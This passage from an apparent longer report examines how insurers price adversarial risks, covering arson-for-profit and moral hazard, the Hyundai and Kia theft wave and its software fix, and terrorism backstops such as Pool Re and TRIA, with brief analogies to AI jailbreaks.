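The traces do not show who made them. An owner who knows the combination can empty the safe himself, damage the door and claim for a burglary. More resistance units would not slow him down. British newspapers of the 1920s and 1930s reported sham burglaries, and Moss notes that insurers wrote their contracts partly to guard against fraud.

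## Fire insurance and arson

Fire insurers have worried since at least the eighteenth century that customers might burn their own buildings. An owner who does this has an advantage over one who fakes a burglary, because the fire destroys much of the evidence.

### Which fires a policy covers

A standard American homeowners policy covers fire damage unless one of its exclusions applies. Molk notes in *Playing with Fire?* that one exclusion removes coverage for any loss the policyholder causes on purpose. If a stranger burns the house down, the insurer normally pays the owner just as it would after an electrical fault. Georgia's statute on payouts for destroyed buildings makes a similar exception for fraud or criminal fault.

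Insurers already cover arson by outsiders at ordinary prices. A vandal or a jealous neighbour usually doesn't care whether his victim has a policy, so insurance doesn't make these fires more common. But an owner may burn down his own building to collect the insurance.

It is often hard to tell an owner's fire from a stranger's, because an owner can hire someone to set the fire and be elsewhere at the time. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Role of the Insurance Industry in Dealing with Arson-for-Profit* (1979), a hired arsonist in Minneapolis escaped prosecution because Minnesota then defined arson as a fire started without the owner's consent. Insurance policies also exclude fires the owner arranges, but in Minnesota's law the exclusion protected the criminal.

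### Character and temptation

*Moral Hazard and the Assessment of Insurance Risk in Eighteenth- and Early-Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Pearson, 2002) draws on the records of nearly fifty British fire offices. Merchants were used to dealing with people whose reputations they knew, but an office that sold thousands of policies could not know all its customers. The offices developed imperfect ways of judging both the building and the person. Underwriters also relied on prejudice, treating Jewish and Irish customers as particular problems.

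The term "moral hazard" came later. In *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, Baker (1996) reports that the earliest use he could find was in an American fire insurance guide first published in 1862, which defined it as the danger from motives to destroy property by fire or to permit its destruction. In 1867 the insurer Aetna told its agents to consider moral hazard before anything else. They were to ask whether an applicant had good habits, whether he was a stranger, whether his business made money, whether his stock was old and unsaleable, and whether he had been trying to sell up. Some of these questions concern the applicant's character, and others concern his possible motives.

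Insurers usually charged more for a building that was likely to burn by accident, but they refused applicants they distrusted. Baker finds this odd, since an insurer could in principle charge a higher premium to a group that would have more fires, even if some of them were arson. In 1855 a trade journal had proposed grading premiums by character. Baker argues that insurers turned away disreputable people because critics saw insurance as gambling and an encouragement to crime, and refusing such applicants helped make the business respectable.

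Insurers also have a practical reason to refuse doubtful applicants rather than charge them more. Suppose an insurer knows that two of 100 such applicants will burn down buildings insured for $20,000 each, but not which two. Covering the $40,000 loss would take a surcharge of $400 per customer. If that makes half of the 98 honest customers leave, the remaining 51 customers must each pay $784. The two arsonists will stay, because each expects to collect $20,000. A surcharge can cover the cost of carelessness, but it is more likely to drive away honest customers than people who plan a fire.

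Economists later gave the term a broader meaning. Kenneth Arrow borrowed it from the insurance trade for a 1963 article on medical care, and it now usually refers to insurance weakening the incentive to prevent a loss or limit its cost. An owner who never replaces the battery in his smoke alarm because he is insured is an example, even if he is honest.

### Taking the profit out of a fire

Leaving aside conscience, an owner who is thinking of burning his building can work out

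expected gain = (chance that the insurer pays × payout) − value of the building − cost and risk of the crime

Insurers can lower the payout or the chance of payment. The table uses two buildings from the Senate study and adds one insured for exactly its value. The last column shows how likely payment must be for the owner to break even, before counting the cost of the crime and the risk of prison.

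| Building | Value | Insured for | Break-even chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa, burned for profit | $30,000 (purchase price) | $290,000 | 10% |
| Burned soon after the owner insured it | $27,000 | $90,000 | 30% |
| Insured at its value | $30,000 | $30,000 | 100% |

If the insurer pays the full amount of the policy, it would have to reject about nine claims in ten to make fires like the one in Tampa unprofitable. If it never pays more than the building is worth, the owner cannot gain from a fire even when he is certain to be paid. Insurers have therefore long regarded over-insurance, meaning cover for more than the property's value, as the main danger. The standard policy limits the payment to the cost of replacing the building, however much cover the owner has bought.

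Other measures do much less against arson. Deductibles make the owner bear the first part of a loss, typically $500 or $1,000, which hardly matters to someone who expects to collect the price of a house. Insurers also generally require an owner to rebuild before he can collect the full replacement cost, so he cannot keep the difference in value between an old house and a new one as cash.

Even a payout equal to the building's official value can tempt an owner who has no buyer. Baker quotes a 1904 insurance handbook, which warned that when the insurer offers the best price for a building, even an honest owner "would not be angered by the discovery that it had been burned".

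Baker doubts that insurers followed their own rules. Agents earned a commission, commonly 15% of the premium, and kept it even if the building burned, so they earned less whenever they turned someone away or sold a smaller policy. A survey of Illinois property, published in 1937, concluded that 28% of fire policies on buildings and land were void because the owners had breached clauses meant to control moral hazard. Insurers could not have enforced those clauses consistently and stayed in business. They also had no way to tell whether their rules worked, because nobody tracked the losses of the people they had rejected.

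### Arson for profit in the 1970s

The US Fire Administration counted 146,500 deliberate or suspicious fires in 1976 and 177,000 in 1977, a 21% increase. Insurers reported paying more than $1.6 billion for arson losses in 1977. In May 1978, two senators decided to send a questionnaire to 15 of the country's largest fire insurers, and their subcommittee held four days of hearings that August and September. The companies' individual answers stayed anonymous.

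| Practice | Insurers, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Regularly inspected a property before covering it | 0 |
| Said they fully investigated every suspected arson, whatever the cost | 11 |
| Said they might settle with a suspected arsonist if investigating cost too much | 4 |
| Required no training in detecting arson for claims adjusters | 5 |
| Kept totals of the buildings they insured and those lost to fire | 8 |
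| Had no plans to collect better data on arson | 9 |

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised the companies mainly for how they sold policies. They relied on agents, who often never saw the building and earned more when they sold more cover. The head of Houston's arson squad testified that he had needed a full medical examination to add $10,000 to his life insurance, but could add $50,000 to his home insurance with a telephone call.

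The way insurers handled claims also made arson more attractive. Joseph Carter, a former claims adjuster convicted in the Tampa arson conspiracy, described confronting suspicious owners and getting them to accept less than the full amount. This saved the insurer money and avoided a lawsuit. But if the owner of the Tampa building had settled for half, he would still have received $145,000, nearly five times what he paid for it. Subcommittee investigators also confirmed a television report that arson rings knew which companies paid most easily and preferred them.

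The insurers had reasons to settle. The $1.6 billion works out to about $9,000 for each of the 177,000 fires. This average is crude, but it suggests that a long investigation often cost more than it could save. State laws required insurers to decide quickly whether to pay, and courts could punish delays with heavy damages. The head of security investigations at Farmers Insurance testified that his company had paid $4 million for giving the police information that damaged a policyholder. The Alliance of American Insurers, a trade association, replied that the rise in arson was "completely beyond the control of insurance underwriters".

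The evidence against the companies varies in strength. Carter's claim that 99% of arson for profit involved deliberate over-insurance was one man's impression, and several other witnesses were also criminals. The companies' admission that they did not regularly inspect buildings before insuring them is much stronger evidence, because they had no reason to invent it. The figures for arson itself are weak. The subcommittee estimated that arson for profit was growing by up to 25% a year, but an Allstate manager had said in 1975 that insurers did not know how serious the problem was, and only eight of the 15 companies kept even basic totals.

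In many cities, insurers could not simply refuse doubtful buildings. After the riots of the 1960s, a 1968 federal law encouraged states to set up FAIR (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements) plans. Under a typical plan, a state's insurers jointly covered property that none of them would accept alone. A plan could reject a building because it was in dangerous condition, but not solely because of its neighbourhood. This helped honest owners whom insurers had abandoned, but it weakened the insurers' oldest defence against arson, which was refusing cover. Sharing the losses also gave each company less reason to investigate. A company that bore 5% of a plan's losses would save only $500 by defeating a false $10,000 claim.

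Historians still disagree about how many of the fires owners arranged. Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025) focuses on landlords and argues that FAIR plan policies made burning profitable. Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010), a history of New York's fires, puts more of the blame on the city for closing fire stations in poor districts. The national counts do not resolve this because they combine deliberate fires with merely suspicious ones and do not show who set them. Some fires may fit neither account, since an owner who stopped repairing the wiring could collect insurance after an accidental fire.

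### What insurers and states changed

Insurers had started to respond before the Senate hearings. In 1978 the industry drew up nearly 40 recommendations and formed a committee to coordinate its work on arson. The Insurance Committee for Arson Control's *Current Arson Issues* (1980) describes its main legal reform, a model law that the Alliance of American Insurers had drafted in 1977 to let insurers and investigators share information.

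Under the model law, an insurer has to notify the authorities of a suspicious fire, and the notice counts as a request for an official investigation. Fire marshals, police and prosecutors can demand the insurer's file on the owner, including earlier claims, and can share what they know in return. The insurer is immune from lawsuits over the information it provides unless the owner can prove malice. This immunity matters most early in an investigation, when the insurer may have only a suspicion and the policyholder could otherwise sue it for libel.

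Ohio passed what was probably the first law of this kind in 1976, and by 1980 forty states had some version. Only nine had all the main parts of the model law, and many left out the provision that let the authorities share information with insurers. The insurers' committee acknowledged that the model law lacked specific privacy protections. An insurer might, for example, refuse someone cover because of an unproven police suspicion. In a 1980 survey of 30 state insurance commissioners, only one had received a complaint about sharing, though people may not have known their files were shared.

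Connecticut went further and protected insurers that reported a possible arson before any fire. Many insurers were wary of this because the law did not define a potential arson. An early warning could save the building and its tenants, but the only evidence would be signs such as unpaid taxes or a sudden increase in cover, which also apply to many honest owners.

It is hard to say how much these reforms reduced arson. Molk cites a later estimate of about 50,000 intentional property fires a year, far below the 177,000 of 1977, but the earlier count included suspicious fires. Policing, the property market and the condition of cities also changed in the meantime.

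### Laws that fix the payout in advance

If owners respond to money, they should burn more houses where insurers have to pay more than a house is worth. Eighteen American states have valued-policy laws, which require the insurer to pay the full amount of the policy when a fire completely destroys a house, even if the house was worth half as much. States began passing these laws in 1874 because insurers had been collecting premiums on large policies and then paying only the value of the building. Insurers called the laws an invitation to arson, and after New Hampshire passed one in 1885, they refused to issue policies in the state for five years.

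Molk tested the insurers' prediction with 4.1 million home insurance claims from 2002 to 2011, each recorded as fire or smoke, burglary, theft, vandalism or destruction of personal property. He compared the odds that a claim was for fire in states with and without the laws, allowing for differences in house prices, building costs, income, unemployment, vacant housing and foreclosure rules.

The odds that a claim was for fire were lower in states with valued-policy laws, at 83% to 84% of the odds elsewhere. The insurers had predicted the opposite. If 28% of claims are for fire in a state without such a law, the odds are 28 to 72, or 0.39. Multiplying by 0.83 gives odds of 0.32 in a state with the law, which is about 24% of claims.

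Molk's second test used a May 2008 decision in which Louisiana's Supreme Court unexpectedly held that the state's valued-policy law did not apply to ordinary homeowners policies. If the law had been encouraging arson, fire's share of claims should have fallen afterwards compared with other states. Instead, the odds that a claim was for fire rose by about 23% relative to Mississippi and Texas, and by about 55% relative to all the states that still had such laws.

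These results don't show that owners ignore money. The database does not separate arson from accidents or total losses from partial ones, and the laws affect only total losses. If a few more owners burned their houses, the increase might not show up in a database made up mostly of thefts, burglaries and small fires. Molk also measured fire's share of claims rather than the number of fires per house, so a fall in burglary claims in Louisiana would have raised that share without any extra fires. The Louisiana test covers only one state, in a year when the housing market was collapsing, although Molk allowed for changes in house prices.

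Molk suggests that owners may not know about the laws and that insurers may react to them. An insurer that has to pay the full amount of a policy has a good reason to check the value of the house before selling the policy. If insurers did this, the laws made them do what the Senate subcommittee had asked for, and the lower share of fire claims is partly evidence that limiting cover works.

In some versions of Molk's analysis, fire's share of claims was higher where house prices had recently fallen. Falling prices mostly reflect a drop in the value of land, which the policy does not insure, so they should barely change the payout. Molk thinks owners may respond to what they believe the insurer will pay. If so, insurers cannot predict owners' behaviour from the wording of the policy alone.

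### How arson enters the price

An insurer that sets its premiums from past losses already charges for arson, because those losses include fires set by strangers and undetected arson by owners. This works as long as the amount of arson stays fairly steady, and it can work even when arson grows fast. If a house's expected fire loss is $200 a year and arson accounts for $20 of it, a 25% rise in arson adds only $5, or 2.5%. Insurers facing heavy losses from arson in the 1860s agreed to raise their rates. A trade journal objected that this made honest customers pay for other people's crimes. The higher rates also did nothing for the tenants and firefighters whom the fires endangered.

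Raising premiums doesn't work when the extra fires are concentrated in one place. If the same increase happens entirely in a district that holds 5% of the insurer's policies, the extra cost is $100 per house instead of $5, and the expected loss rises from $200 to $300. If the insurer raises premiums to match, honest owners who can find cheaper cover will leave, and the share of customers who plan a fire will rise. If it stops selling there, honest owners lose their insurance or turn to the FAIR plan. The insurer then has to change whom it covers and for how much, and the police have to catch the people setting the fires.

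The same numbers help explain why insurers and their critics disagreed about inspections. If an inspection costs $30, inspecting every house to avoid an average extra loss of $5 wastes money, as the companies argued. Inspecting only the district where the extra loss is $100 per house is worthwhile if it prevents a third of that loss. Witnesses at the Senate hearings had proposed something similar, with inspections triggered by unusual circumstances or made at random.

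To choose the right district, an insurer needs to know where suspicious fires are happening, including in buildings that other companies insure. The American Insurance Association closed its fraud and arson bureau and its file of arson losses in 1970, but it had set up a new register of property losses by the time the Senate study appeared in 1979.

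## Thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars after 2020

Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States with a weakness that for years had little effect on theft claims. After 2020, claims rose to several times their old level because of a change in the attackers, not the cars. These figures come from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a nonprofit research organisation that collects claims data from American car insurers.

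### A missing part

The cars had no electronic immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. According to HLDI, immobilisers were standard on 9% of model lines in the 1990 model year, 62% in 2000 and 97% in 2021. HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) reports that in 2015 they were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. The two companies did not close the gap until the 2022 model year.

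HLDI found in 2013 that thieves sometimes picked out older Honda Civics and Accords because they lacked immobilisers, so insurers had reason to think the same weakness mattered in Hyundais and Kias. Yet theft claims for Hyundais and Kias stayed close to the national average until 2020, even though an inspection would have shown that the cars were easy to steal. A weakness can exist for years before it affects the rate of loss. An insurer who had charged extra for the missing immobilisers from 2011 would have overcharged for about nine years and probably lost customers to rivals who didn't.

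### Claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years

HLDI measures claim frequency as the number of claims per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each. The theft figures come from comprehensive cover, the part of an American car policy that pays for theft and for damage not caused by crashes. They include thefts of contents and parts as well as whole cars. Most insurers don't tell HLDI which kind of theft a claim was for, so it counts a claim as a whole-vehicle theft if the payment is close to the car's value.

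In the table, "eligible" cars are those that could receive the anti-theft software update the makers introduced in February 2023. The 2023 half-year figures come from *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, published by HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The peak rates and the late-2024 figure are calculated from percentage falls that HLDI reports.

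| Cars | Period | Theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years |
|---|---|---|
| All makes | Every month, 2019 to 2024 | under 3 |
| All Hyundais and Kias | January to June 2023 | 11.5 |
| All Hyundais and Kias | July to December 2023 | 11.7 |
| All Hyundais and Kias | July to December 2024 | about 5 |
| Eligible Hyundais | Peak, mid-2023 | about 37 |
| Eligible Hyundais | December 2024 | nearly 11 |
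| Eligible Kias | Peak, mid-2023 | about 31 |
| Eligible Kias | December 2024 | about 10 |

Suppose an insurer in 2019 covered 10,000 eligible Hyundais and expected three theft claims per 1,000 cars a year, roughly the national rate, or 30 in total. Chance would typically have moved that total by five or six, but at the peak rate the insurer would have received about 370 claims. A larger sample from 2019 would not have helped it predict the increase, because the 2019 rate was accurate for a time when few thieves knew how easy these cars were to steal.

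The theft rate also varied by place, and HLDI reports that the problem spread to more states over time. USAFacts, which compiles government data, found that by the end of 2022 Hyundais and Kias made up half of the vehicles stolen in several cities, while in at least eight others their thefts had barely changed. HLDI modeled Hyundai claims from 2023 and 2024, controlling for the model of car, the driver and vehicle density. Its estimates imply that an eligible Hyundai in Washington, D.C., had about 20 times the theft claim frequency of a similar one in Massachusetts. The cars were the same in both places, though some of the gap exists for every make because car theft is generally more common in some places.

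### How the knowledge spread

The usual explanation is that teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the Kia Boyz posted videos on social media, other people learned from them, and the thefts spread across the country. HLDI attributes the rise partly to such videos, but its theft figures for the two makes started rising in mid-2020, two years before the trend became national news.

*Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) summarises a study by P. Jeffrey Brantingham of UCLA and colleagues, who used Los Angeles police records going back to 2000. Before the pandemic, thieves there took about 37 Hyundai Sonatas a week. The number started to climb in February 2021 and reached 94 in one week that April. The researchers tested whether thefts in Los Angeles and national searches for "Kia Boys" helped to predict each other, and found that the thefts rose first. They think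 word of mouth spread the knowledge, but they don't claim to have shown that social media had no effect. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026), which covers one city's thefts from 2000 to 2022, dates the rise to 2020. The share of stolen Hyundais and Kias that were from model years 2011 to 2021, when most of these models lacked an immobiliser, rose from 80.5% in 2019 to 94% in 2021 and 2022, evidently because thieves had learned which cars to take.

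The Los Angeles result doesn't rule out a large effect from the videos in other cities. In most of the cities USAFacts covered, Hyundais and Kias were less than 10% of stolen vehicles until the summer of 2022, and in some of them the sharp rise came after the videos became popular. Word of mouth may have started the thefts in some cities, and the videos may have spread them to others. An insurer who waited for the trend to appear online would still have missed the first year or more of the rise.

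A rough formula separates the causes:

thefts = people who know how and want to × attempts per person × chance that an attempt succeeds

Only the last term depends mainly on the car, and it had been high for these cars since 2011. The first two rose after 2020, partly because many thieves wanted a joyride rather than money. An insurer could look up a car's value, but value was therefore a poor guide to how many people would try to steal it.

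### What insurers did

An insurer can respond by raising its prices, but it usually does so late. Janet Ruiz, an insurance industry spokeswoman, told Crosstown's *Los Angeles car thefts sped up in 2022* (2023) that insurers build the cost of theft into their rates "over time". In an invented example of this delay, claims per 1,000 cars run at 3, 3, 3, 12, 35, 15 and 8 in successive years, and the insurer bases each year's price on the average of the previous three.

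| Year | Claims the price covers | Actual claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 35 |
| 6 | 17 | 15 |
| 7 | 21 | 8 |

The insurer loses a lot of money in years 4 and 5 and overcharges in year 7, when the danger has mostly passed. An insurer who expects this has good reason to stop selling new policies on the affected cars until the rate settles. Many of the cars became nearly uninsurable, according to Walford, and Hyundai teamed up with AAA, the motoring organisation, to offer cover.

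About 200 insurers have also sued Hyundai and Kia, for more than $1 billion in total. An insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever was responsible for the loss. In November 2023 a federal judge, ruling on unproven allegations, wrote that "the level of fault is almost entirely on the defendants", according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade magazine. Kia replied that its cars met federal safety and theft-protection standards.

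The case is still going. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers Demand Inclusion of Kia, Hyundai Parents in Theft Suits* (2025) reports that the court dropped the Korean parent companies from the suits in 2024, and that the insurers argued on appeal that those companies had made the decisions about the American models. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reports that the insurers won the appeal. If they also win at trial, part of the cost of the weakness will fall on the companies that could have removed it cheaply when they built the cars. Such a judgment would not substitute for a correct price, because it would come years after insurers paid the claims.

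### What the update did

The software update was free, and updated cars carry a window sticker to warn thieves. After a driver locks an updated car with the key fob, it starts only with a key in the ignition. Hyundai and Kia also offered protective hardware for the ignition and reimbursement programmes. They agreed a $145 million settlement with owners, which an appeals court upheld in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*). The settlement covered 8.3 million vehicles, according to Motor1, so it comes to about $17 per car. Under an agreement with 35 state attorneys general, the companies will fit free hardware to more than 4 million cars and put immobilisers in all future US models (Shepardson, 2025, *Hyundai, Kia Agree to Retrofit 4M US Vehicles to Address Theft Concerns*).

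HLDI had the identification number of every eligible car and the date of any update. It compared claims for updated and non-updated cars in 2023 and 2024, adjusting for the car model, state, driver, deductible and month.

| Type of claim | Updated cars compared with non-updated |
|---|---|
| All theft | 46% lower |
| Whole-vehicle theft | 52% lower |
| Vandalism | 50% higher |

HLDI attributes the vandalism to thieves who still broke into updated cars but could not start them. In the second half of 2023, Hyundais and Kias had 11.7 theft claims and 9 vandalism claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years. If a group of non-updated cars had those rates, the update would remove about 5.4 theft claims and add about 4.5 vandalism claims. The insurer would receive nearly as many claims as before but would save money, because a stolen car usually costs more than a broken window.

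Insurers would probably not save 46% if every owner installed the update. Owners who visit a dealer for the update may also park more carefully, which HLDI could not measure. A thief who fails to start an updated car may steal a non-updated one instead, which would raise the rate for non-updated cars and make the update look more effective than it is. HLDI's estimate has fallen from 53% in its first evaluation, HLDI (2024), to 48% and then 46%, mainly because claims for non-updated cars also fell.

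Claim frequency for eligible Hyundais fell by 71% between mid-2023 and December 2024. By then, 41% of them had received the update, according to HLDI. If the update cut claims by 46% on those cars and did nothing for the others, it would have lowered the overall rate by only 19%. Insurance Journal's *Hyundai, Kia's Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) gives Hyundai's own figure of 68% updated, which may differ because HLDI's count includes cars that have since been scrapped. With that figure, the same calculation gives a drop of only 31%.

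HLDI's model gives a similar result. Its month-by-month estimates imply that theft claims for Hyundais that never received the update fell by about 62% between July 2023 and December 2024. This figure is approximate because the model assumes that the update worked equally well in every month.

The reasons fewer people tried are less clear. The update may have protected other cars too, because a thief who has failed once or twice may give up on the make. HLDI's Matt Moore expected claims to fall as thieves learned about the update and "the fad gets stale". Insurance Journal also reports that stealing cars for parts became less lucrative as supply shortages eased. The evidence doesn't separate these causes, but a developer who credited a product fix with the whole of a similar fall would overstate its effect severalfold.

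### Thefts through 2025

National counts, which extend a year past HLDI's data, show that the decline continued. The National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an industry body that fights insurance crime, counted 659,880 stolen vehicles in 2025 (*U.S. Vehicle Thefts Experience Historic Decline*, 2026). Automotive Addicts gives NICB's figures for Hyundai and Kia's share of the total. The last two columns are calculated from the total and these shares.

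| Year | All thefts | Hyundai and Kia share | Hyundais and Kias | Other makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 1,020,000 | 21% | about 214,000 | about 806,000 |
| 2024 | 850,708 | 16% | about 136,000 | about 715,000 |
| 2025 | 659,880 | 14% | about 92,000 | about 568,000 |

Thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by about 57% in two years and thefts of other makes fell by about 30%, so part of the Hyundai and Kia decline reflects a general fall in car theft. The Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen car in the country in 2025, with 21,732 thefts, down from 48,445 in 2023, according to Jalopnik's *These Are The Top 10 Most Stolen Cars Of 2025*. These counts aren't adjusted for how many of each car are on the road.

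Forecasters disagree about how long thefts will stay high. Moore expects Hyundai and Kia claim rates to fall gradually to the level of other brands. Brantingham and colleagues expect thefts of vulnerable Sonatas in Los Angeles to stay above normal until about 2042. They base this on the Honda Civic and the Toyota Camry, whose older models remained attractive to thieves for 20 to 30 years after the makers added anti-theft chips. Their forecast covers one model in one city, and it depends on thieves remembering these cars as they remembered the Civic.

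Both forecasts could turn out right because they use different data. HLDI counts only cars with comprehensive cover, which owners often drop as a car ages. Brantingham and colleagues expect the vulnerable cars to move through the used market into poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer owners are likely to pay for that cover. Theft claims could then return to normal while thefts continue among owners without it.

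### Where the comparison with AI stops

As with a jailbreak, one piece of shared knowledge exposed every copy of the product at once. But a car thief has to be there in person and can be caught, so thefts could grow only as fast as the number of people willing to take that risk. Even in the worst week of August 2022, thieves in Los Angeles took 134 Sonatas, and HLDI's claim rate took about three years to peak. Someone with a working jailbreak can run it thousands of times from another country, so an insurer or certifier would have much less time to notice the problem.

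AI systems are easier to repair when they run on the developer's own computers. The developer can change the model or its filters for all users at once, while Hyundai and Kia had to persuade millions of owners to visit a dealer. After nearly two years, HLDI counted about 40% of eligible cars as updated. Open-weight models are more like the cars because users run their own copies, but the developer has no list of owners to write to.

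## Terrorism insurance and government backstops

The Kia and Hyundai thefts surprised car insurers, but they soon had thousands of claims to base new prices on. Terrorism insurers may wait decades between large losses, and attackers can study the defences that followed the last attack. In Britain and the United States, insurers covered terrorism with little thought, then refused to cover it, and returned when the government agreed to pay part of the largest losses, an arrangement called a backstop.

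### Britain in 1992 and 1993

Until the early 1990s, British commercial property policies normally covered damage from bombs, other explosions and fires. In April 1992 the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, set off a large bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in the City of London. Later that year reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, announced that they would stop covering terrorist damage to commercial property. Insurers were unwilling to carry the risk alone because many of the country's most expensive buildings stand close together in the City.

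The government agreed to guarantee a new reinsurer, Pool Re, which the industry founded in 1993. The insurers that own and use Pool Re sell terrorism cover to businesses, keep a limited share of any loss, and pass the rest to the pool along with the premiums. If a loss exhausts the pool's funds, the Treasury pays and Pool Re repays it from later premiums. Pool Re has paid for several bombings, including those in Bishopsgate in 1993 and Manchester in 1996, without drawing on the guarantee.

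Pool Re charges more in central London than in the countryside, and a business that wants cover has to insure all its properties in Great Britain. Otherwise a retailer with a London flagship and 200 small-town branches could insure only the flagship, and the pool would cover little except likely targets.

### The United States after 11 September

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers also generally covered terrorism without charging for it, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022), an analysis for Congress. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid about two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism because they had no public data or models for pricing it.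 Most state regulators let insurers exclude terrorism from commercial policies, which had long excluded war. Insurers and customers now argue over whether war exclusions apply to cyberattacks by governments.

For most of 2002, terrorism cover was unavailable or very expensive. Lenders often require insurance before they finance a building, so developers warned of cancelled projects and lost jobs. Webel describes the evidence for this damage as largely anecdotal.

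Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure. The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover on terms that don't differ materially from those for other losses, and in return the government shares the cost of large attacks. The Act doesn't set the price. Customers may decline the cover, except in workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, where state law requires terrorism to be included.

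### How the Act divides a loss

The Treasury Secretary first has to certify an attack as terrorism, which requires at least $5 million in insured losses and an intention to coerce the public or the government. The government pays only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year, a threshold called the trigger. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the Act covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

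Suppose an attack causes $10 billion in insured losses, which fall on three insurers.

| Insurer | Eligible premiums | Deductible | Loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5bn | $1bn | $4bn | $1.6bn | $2.4bn |
| B | $20bn | $4bn | $5bn | $4.2bn | $0.8bn |
| C | $10bn | $2bn | $1bn | $1.0bn | nothing |
| Total | | | $10bn | $6.8bn | $3.2bn |

Insurer A has the fewest premiums and receives the most help, because its loss is large for its size.

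The Treasury then has to recover some or all of its money through surcharges on policies, a process called recoupment. The amount depends on a yearly figure for what the industry should be able to bear, $58.7 billion in 2026. If losses are below that figure, the Treasury must collect 140% of what it paid. Here that is about $4.5 billion, or 1.4% of the $327 billion in eligible premiums that insurers reported for 2025. Every business with an eligible policy pays the surcharge, including those that declined terrorism cover.

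A repeat of 11 September would cost about $59 billion. If insurers bore $35 billion of that and the government paid $24 billion, the Treasury would have to recover from policyholders 140% of the gap between $35 billion and $58.7 billion, or about $33 billion. Taxpayers would get back $9 billion more than they had spent, so for an attack of that size the Act is more like an emergency loan than a subsidy.

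Larger attacks expose taxpayers to greater losses. If losses reached $90 billion and insurers and the government each paid half, the Treasury would have to recover only about $19 billion of its $45 billion, and the Secretary could choose whether to collect the rest. Above $100 billion, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, so the owners of damaged buildings bear the remaining losses.

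The Treasury has never paid a claim under the Act because no Secretary has certified an attack. President Obama called the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terror, but insured losses in the kinds of insurance the Act covers did not reach the $5 million required for certification.

The Act expires at the end of 2027, and both chambers of Congress have passed bills to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 in June 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). That bill would raise the certification threshold to $10 million from 2029. Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) reports that the Senate passed its bill unanimously on 28 September. Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026) reports that the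 bills differ on key thresholds, so the two chambers still have to agree on one text.

### Modelling what attackers choose

Insurers can't reliably price terrorism cover from past attacks. No attack on the scale of 11 September occurred in the United States from 2003 to 2025. If the chance were the same every year, those 23 years would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any annual chance up to about 12%. The expected loss from a $59 billion attack would be about $7 billion a year at a 12% chance and about $0.6 billion at 1%.

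The chance of a terrorist attack is unlikely to stay the same, because it depends on attackers' decisions. In 2002 John Major, then at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, and Gordon Woo, of the modelling company Risk Management Solutions, published work that treated the attacker as a player in a game. In Major's model, the attacker weighs the value of a target, the chance of escaping detection, and the chance that an undetected attack will succeed. Spending more on an attack makes it more likely to work but also easier to detect. In Woo's model, attackers prefer easier targets, so when one becomes harder to hit, they turn to another.

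In a simplified example, an attacker who wants to cause the largest expected loss chooses between two targets, an office tower and a shopping centre.

| | Office tower | Shopping centre |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if an attack succeeds | $1,000m | $400m |
| Chance of success at first | 20% | 40% |
| Expected loss from an attack at first | $200m | $160m |
| Chance of success after the tower adds guards and barriers | 10% | 40% |
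| Expected loss from an attack afterwards | $100m | $160m |

The attacker first chooses the tower. After its owner adds protection, the attacker switches to the shopping centre, whose expected loss from the next attempt rises from zero to $160 million although the building itself has not changed. This switch is called target substitution. The protection halves the danger of an attack on the tower, but it reduces the expected loss across both buildings only from $200 million to $160 million.

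An insurer that covered only the tower could therefore offer a large discount for the barriers, while one that covered both buildings could afford only a small one. The barriers also cut the chance of success at the tower below 16%, the point at which an attack on either building would cause the same expected loss. Protecting the tower alone beyond that point could not reduce the total expected loss. In Major's model, the defender does best by spreading protection so that every target worth attacking is equally attractive.

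A fraudster who switches to a chatbot that is easier to break is making the same kind of choice. But the terrorism models may assume too much about terrorists, who may care more about a building's fame than its insured value or may misjudge how well it is guarded. Even a correct model of how attackers choose targets would predict only where they are likely to strike, not how often they will try.

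### Asking experts how often

Modelling companies asked people who had worked in intelligence and counterterrorism to estimate how often attackers would attempt an attack, which weapons they would use and which kinds of target they would prefer. This is called expert elicitation. In one common version, the Delphi method, experts make their estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own.

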